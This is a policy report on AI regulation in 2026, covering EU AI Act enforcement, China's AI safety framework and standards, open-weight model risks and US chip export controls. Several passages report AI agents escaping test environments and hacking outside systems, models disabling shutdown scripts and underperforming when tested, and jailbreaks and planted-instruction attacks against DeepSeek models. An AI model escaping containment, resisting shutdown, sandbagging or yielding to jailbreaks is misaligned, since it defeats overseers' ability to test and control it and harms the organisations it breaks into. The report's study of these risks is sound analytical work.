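For the first year, the Commission could only talk to providers. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or take it off the European market. It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office still prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues and keeps its formal powers for when these fail.

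The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had reported them by 26 August, before the date of 29 August given in a law firm's article on Mondaq. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about twenty received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), which does not name the Chinese companies. If a provider's answers are insufficient,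 the AI Office can then test the model itself.

The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic followed two incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. In Anthropic's case, a configuration error had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Euronews reported that both companies volunteered documents, which the AI Office found inadequate.

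Some lawyers say that the Act does not cover these incidents because it exempts research and testing before release (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Commission has a reasonable reply, since its FAQ lists development, alongside sale and use, as a source of the systemic risks that providers must assess. That reply is stronger for a company that already sells a closely related model in Europe than for one that has released nothing there. If the lawyers are right, the Act has a large gap, because an agent can escape and do damage before its developer sells anything.

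Staffing is another weakness. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the new powers took effect. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

### A Chinese open-weight model in European hands

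If a German engineering company downloads Kimi K2 Thinking, trains it further on its own manuals and sells the result as a technical assistant, Moonshot remains the provider of the original model and keeps the duties that go with it. Moonshot could avoid those duties by explicitly excluding the EU from the model's distribution. Meta did something similar in 2025, when its licence for Llama 4 denied EU-based companies the right to use the multimodal models directly. A European company that built an excluded model into its product anyway could itself become responsible for the model.

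The German company becomes a model provider only if its additional training takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Kimi K2 Thinking that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and training on a set of manuals would need a tiny fraction of that. If a company cannot find out the original figure, it can use the fixed limits in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, which are a third of 10²³ operations for ordinary models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. The Commission deliberately set the threshold high. A spokesperson said in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that many European businesses modify existing models and that small changes should not bring the full set of duties.

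A company that crosses the limit has to document only its own changes and new training data, unless the model has systemic risk. In that case, the company takes on all the safety duties and must notify the Commission. Even below the limit, the German company is responsible for its assistant as an AI system and must meet the Act's transparency rules, which also apply to open-source systems. If it suspects that Moonshot has broken the rules for model providers, it can complain to the Commission.

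Those rules are hard to enforce against Moonshot. An open-source developer below the systemic-risk threshold does not need a European representative, so the Commission may have nobody in the EU to deal with. An order to withdraw the model would not remove copies that companies had already downloaded. A developer that gives its weights away also has much less reason to fear losing European customers than one that sells a paid service there.

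Strict enforcement would also hurt Europe, where some companies use Chinese models. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-design software, and the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to a DeepSeek model, Huxiu reports. The American curbs on Fable 5 gave European companies another reason to want models they can run themselves.

### American pressure and the Digital Omnibus

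In his Paris speech in February 2025, Vice-President Vance also objected to European rules for American technology companies. The dispute then moved into trade talks. In a joint statement that August, the EU and the United States agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" but did not name the AI Act. In November the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. Trump later accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it fined Google, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

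The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the original duties were due to start. It mainly delays the rules for high-risk systems, which are those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit and policing, or for safety functions in products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates.

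| Rule | Original date | Date under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
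| Commission enforcement against model providers | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |

The evidence that Washington caused the delay is mostly timing. Naftemporiki's *Η Ευρώπη μπορεί να κερδίσει την κούρσα της AI* reported in May 2025 that Brussels was open to amending its AI rules under pressure from the market and the United States. Virkkunen told the newspaper that she had heard the American statements, but that the EU had its own values and that simplification was mainly for small companies. Lutnick made his offer on steel five days after the Commission published its proposal, so the offer cannot explain the proposal, though earlier pressure might have contributed.

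There is more direct evidence for European causes than for foreign pressure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, attributes the delay to late technical standards, which companies need in order to know how to comply, and to the slow creation of national supervisory bodies. A legislature would be unlikely to mention foreign pressure in a law's preamble, but the standards were in fact late. The Commission had at first wanted to make the new dates depend on when the standards were ready, as one would expect if late standards were the main problem.

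In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French developer Mistral AI, also publicly called for a two-year pause. The Omnibus was part of a wider campaign as well. *Artificial Intelligence*, by the EU's diplomatic service (the EEAS), lists ten such packages that followed a call by EU leaders for simpler laws, including packages on agriculture and chemicals.

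Judging by what the Omnibus changed, American pressure is also unlikely to have been the main cause of the delay. The EU did not change the rules for general-purpose models, which matter most to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or the date when their enforcement begins. It also gave the AI Office more power over AI systems that these companies build on their own models. Late standards and European lobbying are enough to explain the delay. American companies benefit from it because many sell high-risk systems in Europe, but American pressure probably only made it easier to agree on.

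### Have the EU's rules spread abroad?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules without any treaty. Companies may find it cheaper to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere, and other governments may copy the law. The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Mondaq's *AI Act Beyond The EU* predicts that the AI Act will set a global benchmark in the same way. Virkkunen makes the milder claim that Europe is "helping to set the standards for AI" because international companies take its rules into account, according to Cakirtekin (2026), in *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*.

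Neither the American federal government, which has a voluntary framework, nor Britain has copied the Act. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, much as the EU does. But its threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order rather than the Act.

The Act has had a limited effect on companies. American developers signed the Code and published training summaries that are available worldwide. But several of them had already made similar safety promises in Seoul, so the Code partly made existing practice easier to enforce. Developers can also withhold a product from Europe and change nothing elsewhere, as Meta's Llama licence shows.

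China has many AI rules of its own, and its requirements for labelling AI-generated content became binding before the EU's did. Chinese rules on synthetic media took effect in January 2023, more than a year before the EU adopted its Act. More detailed labelling measures followed on 1 September 2025, eleven months ahead of the European duty. Chinese officials may still have learned from the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act, which already contained a duty to disclose deepfakes.

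The two systems overlap a good deal. In the EU, a provider must put a machine-readable mark on synthetic text, images, audio and video, and a business that publishes a deepfake must disclose it. Chinese providers must add both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata, and online platforms must check for them. Ordinary users in China must also declare AI-generated content when they post it, and may not remove or alter the labels. A private person in the EU who posts an AI-generated picture for fun has no such duty.

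Chinese developers therefore already have much of the technology that the European rule requires, but they did not sign a separate EU code on labelling, which is also voluntary. The code had more than 180 signatories in August, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Meta signed this one, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the only Chinese company that Huxiu could find on the list was the computer maker Lenovo. Huxiu suggests that Chinese developers may fear that expanding further in Europe could lead to limits at home on sending frontier model weights abroad. It also warns that by not signing, they give up a say in how the European rules develop.

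## China's own AI safety rules and what they show

A Chinese company must pass a state review before it offers a chatbot to the public, while the American framework for frontier models is voluntary. A government that can hold back a model at home could also make its companies keep an international promise. But the review mostly covers political and social content. It includes little testing for dangerous abilities, such as planning a cyberattack or helping to make a biological weapon, and China's main official document on loss of control has no legal force.

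### What the state checks before release

China has no general AI law. Its regulators write rules for one technology or use at a time, which The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls a "small-incision" approach. The most important of these rules, the Interim Measures on generative AI services, took effect in August 2023. If a public service could influence opinion, the company must assess the service's security and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The measures apply only to models that a company has offered to the public, so the review would not catch an agent that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

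The assessment consists largely of questions put to the model. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out the method in 2024, along with a list of 31 risks. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, and the rest includes discrimination, stolen business secrets and breaches of privacy. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so it cannot pass by refusing everything. In 2025 China turned its drafts into national standards that still dealt with current harms and not with emerging frontier risks, according to *AI Safety in China #21*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing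 and Singapore.

In 2023 companies held back models for three to six months while the CAC wrote its rules and handled the first approvals, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. He said the approvals were essentially licences then and are now more like registration. Companies still have to run and submit many tests, and the overwhelming majority of that effort goes to content. Sheehan thinks the same system could handle AI-enabled cyberattacks fairly smoothly if the Communist Party came to see them as an equal threat. It would need one major change for open-weight models because the current rules do not cover what users do to a model after its release, according to a July report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

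China's other binding rules, including the labelling requirements of September 2025, add little regulation of dangerous AI capabilities. An amendment in force since January 2026 added AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* treats it as a policy signal that creates no new binding duties for developers. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, measures from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

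State-backed bodies also run tests that models don't have to pass before release. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, launched a safety benchmark in 2024 that included the categories "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". According to the newsletter ChinAI, the benchmark's update for early 2025 gave results only for hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. In July 2026 the authorities began work on another benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists data leaks and hallucinations among the concerns.

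### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

Official Chinese thinking about loss of control over AI has developed mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 writes under the CAC's guidance and has updated every September. This report takes the wording of the first two versions from Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* and the wording of the third from TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

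| Version | What it contains on loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power |
| 2.0, September 2025 | The same could follow a sudden leap in intelligence; preventing loss of control becomes a governing principle |
| 3.0, September 2026 | Reported cases of models that resisted shutdown, deceived testers or broke out of test environments |

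Version 3.0 is much more concrete than the others. Citing industry reports, TC260 describes models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, and models that deliberately did worse once they detected a test. It also describes models that escaped their test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable. In the preface, it warns that AI has begun to show recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, and that the pace might exceed what people can foresee and control.

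The new version also has an appendix on AI agents. It says that an agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, that a person should approve risky operations, and that the operator should cancel an agent's credentials when retiring it. The South Korean news site OhmyNews compares this to how a company hires, supervises and dismisses staff.

Other passages would be less welcome to American negotiators. TC260 calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority", and on catastrophic risks it proposes only to study guidelines that everyone could accept. Its list of safety risks includes export controls by "certain countries" that cut off chips and software. Chinese negotiators can therefore argue that American chip policy belongs in any AI safety talks with Washington.

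The framework creates no duties or penalties, but it can still have an effect, according to OhmyNews, because it shapes national standards, which shape the rules for particular industries that companies then apply. The CAC has been in no hurry to issue new binding law since its generative AI rules, and it keeps its influence through yearly updates to the framework, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

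China has already begun this process for agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and asks developers to be able to detect, block and reverse an agent's improper actions. China is also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which would be the world's first, according to Concordia AI founder Brian Tse in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Regulators could enforce such a standard, but how much of version 3.0's language on deception and shutdown it will contain won't be clear until it is published.

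### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, alongside the Paris summit, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they presented as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) trace it to a small circle of well-connected people, including Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs; Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet; and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report.

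CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. It uses an address and telephone number at Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues find its leaders' claim of government support credible, but the exact relationship is unclear. The network structure lets the government avoid choosing one institution over its rivals. One member, an industrial development centre under the industry ministry, has little background in AI and may be there to advocate for growth.

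In mid-2025, CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad and advised the government. Unlike Britain's government-run institute, it did no testing of its own, though some of its members do test models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published tests for deception and self-replication, and other evaluations test whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

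CnAISDA would have to get findings from its members, whereas the British institute has its own to exchange with other governments. CnAISDA organised the first plenary session on AI safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, but Geopolitechs expected the new World AI Cooperation Organization to sideline it. CnAISDA is still a useful contact for foreign scientists, and its founders' concern about catastrophic risks appears genuine, but it is much less useful as evidence of what China requires of its companies.

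### What Chinese developers do in practice

Chinese developers publish little about frontier risks. Colville writes that many withhold the details of their internal safety tests and have no policy to protect whistleblowers. He searched their technical papers for accidents and found agents that had used network access their test environments already allowed, and some that had crashed internal systems. He found no reports of an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or damaging an outside company. Such accidents may not have happened, but the companies have no duty to tell the public if one does.

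The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against dangerous AI development, compares AI companies on safety twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) found a substantial gap between the three leading companies, all American, and a second group of xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The companies in the second group disclosed too little about their risk assessments and had incomplete safety frameworks.

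In the 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on six subjects, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Anthropic came first with a C+, Meta was fourth, and xAI was seventh, just ahead of DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which was last. This leaves fifth and sixth place for Alibaba and Z.ai, although the article also orders the Chinese companies differently. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, so a poor grade may partly reflect secrecy. Nationality also explains the results poorly, because xAI and Mistral ranked beside DeepSeek and all nine companies failed on existential safety.

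Government tests are better evidence, since they measure how the models behave. In September 2025 the American institute, CAISI, reported on several DeepSeek models. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also twelve times more likely than those built on the American models to follow harmful instructions an attacker had planted in their tasks. CAISI belongs to the department that promotes American AI exports, and developers have since replaced these models. But the newsletter AI Under Heaven reported that in 2026 Britain's institute, which has less of a stake in the rivalry, got past DeepSeek's cyber safeguards simply by asking again.

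Researchers got Moonshot's Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons, and the company began a review, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a British test environment but, unlike the American models, did not try to breach other companies' websites.

Chinese evaluators have also found weaknesses. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most had too few safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Concordia AI also monitors frontier models itself. Its *AI Safety in China* reports that safeguards against misuse had improved by May 2026, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold.

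Limited compute is part of the reason. Industry observers told The Standard that many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training and use what they have to improve their models' abilities. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) says the shortage also takes up engineers' time. More chips might make Chinese models harder to jailbreak, but they would do little to reduce companies' secrecy, because publishing test results, answering a survey or protecting whistleblowers takes almost no compute.

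In the autumn of 2026, some companies became more careful. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai had reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the model's weights in August.

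It is hard to remove one ability from a model that is good at programming in general. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot removed dangerous cyber material from its training data, but the resulting model still scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cyber benchmark.

### Should the most dangerous models stay closed?

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3 with open weights, and within a day it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular programming leaderboard. The next day Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). He also called in the speech for constant improvement to the measures against loss of control.

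Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, spoke to the conference by video link. According to The Standard, he proposed that developers find a good way to evaluate open-weight models, withhold those above a threshold of risk and share the rest, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. Most open-weight models would stay open under this rule.

The proposal depends on testing what a model can do after someone has stripped out its safeguards, because a criminal would use that version. Evaluators would also have to allow for later training that adds abilities. Setting the threshold would be difficult because each company would like it to be just above its own newest model. The threshold would work best if both countries applied it, since an attacker needs only one capable open model.

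The Chinese case for openness has some merit, because security teams can adapt open models for defence. After OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because tightly restricted American models had been less useful. In version 3.0 of its framework, TC260 also criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit their safety rules, but it admits in the same paragraph that the safeguards of open models are unreliable too.

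Open models also help attackers. In October, according to Ding and Anderson, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The argument that open models help defenders works best for models of moderate ability. Defenders can get a much stronger model through controlled access, as Anthropic's partners do with Mythos Preview, while an open release gives attackers the same model on the same day.

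Beijing also has political reasons to favour open models. They put Chinese technology into products around the world and win goodwill while American companies keep their models closed. In Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, Graham Webster infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. This inference is reasonable because the state reviews models before release, but the review is mostly about content and may not have assessed this risk.

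Officials seem to be reconsidering. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes signs of a system with different rules for different levels of risk, which would resemble Bengio's proposal. In October the Commerce Ministry published a draft ban on the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. "World-leading" language models could also face limits on their use abroad. Alibaba then released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Concordia AI does not expect the controls to end open-weight releases, and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance, told The Standard that the bar for restricting frontier models was high.

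### How sincere is Beijing?

The most optimistic reading comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements from Chinese leaders, diplomats and scientists. For example, Xi wants AI to be "always under human control", and in 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The October version adds the warnings from TC260's newest framework.

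The quotations show that loss of control has become an acceptable subject in Chinese politics, all the way up to Xi, but they are weak evidence of what China would do. Many of the strongest come from scientists such as Zeng Yi, who do not make policy, and the officials mostly call for international frameworks that would require China to give up nothing today. MIRI also leaves out the framework's passages on innovation as the first priority and on export controls as a safety risk.

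Some sceptics think Beijing means something else by safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals remain central, and that parts of the official idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". The pre-release tests support this view, but they don't prove that officials care only about censorship, because a government can fear both dissent and cyberattacks.

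Other sceptics see safety as a diplomatic tool for China. Critics quoted in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* expect Beijing to use talks as cover for its complaints about export controls. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, sees little willingness in China to make and keep robust safety commitments, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. Singer and colleagues, who are more sympathetic, also think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

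Version 3.0 came out in September, as the earlier versions had, so its release ten days before a planned meeting between Xi and Trump may not have been timed for diplomacy. The foreign ministry did cite the document the next day when journalists asked about American warnings, but diplomacy alone does not easily explain what officials do for a Chinese audience. A senior CAC official warned on 1 September about models that escape test environments, the ministries' agent policy binds nobody abroad, and Party cadres have begun to study foreign theories of catastrophic AI risk, Colville reports.

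Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China offers a better explanation in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. She thinks Beijing takes the risks seriously but rejects the idea that Chinese progress is the problem. This would explain why China Daily dismissed Dario Amodei's call to slow down as a "self-serving bid for profit" in the same season that TC260 warned about recursive self-improvement. Chinese leaders may also be undecided. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said in May that they had opened the subject for discussion but had not made up their minds. That fits the slow movement from frameworks to binding standards, and the state-affiliated think tank's decision to rank loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

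Better evidence would come from decisions that require China to give something up. The 2023 delays show that regulators will hold up a whole industry over content. If they held back a flagship model because of its cyber or biological abilities, and publicly gave that reason, it would be hard to argue that China uses "safety" to mean only censorship. It will also be informative to see whether the mandatory agent standard requires tests for deception and resistance to shutdown, and whether companies that fail them face penalties.

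The proposed export ban could have a motive other than safety, since a government that wanted to keep a weapon for itself would also ban its export. Charles Li of the security research group TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees cyber abilities as strategic assets. If the authorities also limited who could use such models within China, they would be acting against the danger itself.

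Schaefer expects that after a major AI incident Beijing would stop open releases and withhold information about what had happened, as it did with COVID-19. It is not encouraging that Z.ai took down much less sensitive information, a public list of software weaknesses found by GLM-5.3 that the company said were already public. The company now says on its website that future findings will go through state databases.

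## American chip export controls, 2022 to 2026

Chinese developers are short of compute partly because of American export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, and for most of that time it has refused to grant one. President Trump moved to allow some sales in December 2025, but China then held most of the chips at its border. In November 2026 the United States extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The controls have also made compute more expensive in China and have probably slowed the country's AI development by some months. There is no public sign that either government has traded chips for a safety commitment.

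### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, lists goods and technology by their technical specifications. A seller needs a licence to send a listed item to certain countries, and BIS reviews the application under a published policy. BIS nearly always refuses under a "presumption of denial", but weighs each application under case-by-case review. It can therefore allow or block sales of listed items to China by changing the review policy, without changing the list.

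American rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Nvidia designs its chips in California but has them made in Taiwan, so without this provision a sale from Taiwan to Shanghai could escape the controls. BIS has applied the same logic to Chinese chips. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" American rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

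A second list, the Entity List, names customers. Sellers need a licence to supply a listed company, which in most cases amounts to a ban, according to Wiley Rein's *Commerce Expands EAR End-User Controls With New "50 Percent Rule"* (2025). A listed company could get round the ban by buying through a subsidiary, so in September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies. Six weeks later it suspended the new rule as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its newest controls on rare earths. The rule is due to return on 10 November 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025).

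The United States also restricts exports of chipmaking equipment, because China could avoid the chip controls by making its own chips. These restrictions depend on allies, since ASML in the Netherlands and companies in Japan make essential equipment, and both countries set their own export rules. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added equipment for making certain chips below 16 nanometres, apparently to match recent Dutch and Japanese restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. BIS aligned further controls with those of partner governments in its *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024). If the Netherlands or Japan relaxed its rules, Chinese factories could buy equipment there that American companies may not sell them.

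In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, to its export controls. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes that month's rules as aiming to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its efforts to build its own semiconductor industry.

### The formula for a chip's power

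BIS measures chips by "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Chips process shorter numbers faster, and multiplying speed by bit length offsets this. For example, Nvidia's H20 performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 148 trillion on 16-bit numbers, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Both give a TPP of 2,368. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives a TPP of 15,832 for the H100 and H200, which corresponds to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

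| Nvidia chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Compared with the 4,800 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | about half |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 times |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 times |

The 4,800 threshold applies to any data-centre chip. A lower threshold of 1,600 applies to chips with a high "performance density", meaning a lot of processing power for their area. This prevents companies from selling small chips that customers could combine into a powerful machine. The lower threshold probably explains why the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the H100 and H200 at almost ten times the limit. The H20 is above 1,600, but its performance density is low enough that the lower threshold does not apply to it.

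TPP leaves out memory, which is a serious weakness. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP because they use the same processor design, but the H200 has more and faster memory, so it is better at inference, the running of trained models. According to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, even the H20, which has a much lower TPP, is 20% faster than the H100 at inference. A chip with a low TPP can therefore serve many customers, and companies now also use inference to train models.

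### Four years of changes

The first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered advanced chips, computers that contain them, and supercomputers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the rule, justified it by citing China's military modernisation. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose slower connections between chips kept them below the original limits.

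In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped using connection speed as a test and introduced the density rule, which covered both chips. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also extended the licence requirement to many more countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they take delivery. Companies had wanted more time to adapt to the 2022 rule, but BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Nvidia then cut its chips down again to make the H20.

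President Biden's last major rule, the "diffusion rule" of January 2025, was much broader. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exemptions for 18 allies, caps for many other countries and near-certain refusal for China. It would also have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). In May 2025, before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

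The administration was less consistent about the H20. In April 2025 it required a licence for the chip, which stopped sales to China, and in July it told Nvidia that it would grant licences after all. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with a 25% fee for the American government, according to the law-firm site JD Supra. An H200 has more than six times the TPP of an H20.

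The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this policy into effect. The rule of 15 January moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It also limited their memory bandwidth, which partly corrects the weakness of the formula. Sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to American customers, and the exporter must show that these sales will not delay American orders. The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely. An independent laboratory must also test the chips in the United States before export. Because the chips must enter the country first, Washington can collect its 25% as an import tariff.

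### Why few H200s reached China

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived in China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Reuters reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by mid-August (*Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026).

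Chinese companies wanted many more, but their government would not let the chips in. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Beijing does not want to become more dependent on American technology. In July officials reportedly told companies they could buy a combined total of fewer than 200,000 for training and should prefer Chinese chips for inference.

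Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed sales of the H200 and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, confirmed this on 17 November but gave no reason for stopping, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). If that quarter's sales had covered the whole Hong Kong stockpile, the average price would have been only $4,000 a chip, which is implausibly low, so they cannot account for most of the stockpile.

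American checks on buyers also look weak. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* reports that BIS approved a company called New Matrix to buy the chips, and that The New York Times found the company's registered building empty. New Matrix's owners have ties to a private equity firm under American restrictions. Two analysts suspect that New Matrix is a front for associates of that firm, but the evidence so far consists of corporate records and the empty building.

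### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent one in Malaysia and use it over the internet, while the chip stayed with its foreign owner. According to the National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, partly to serve this demand and probably also because some chips went on to China illegally.

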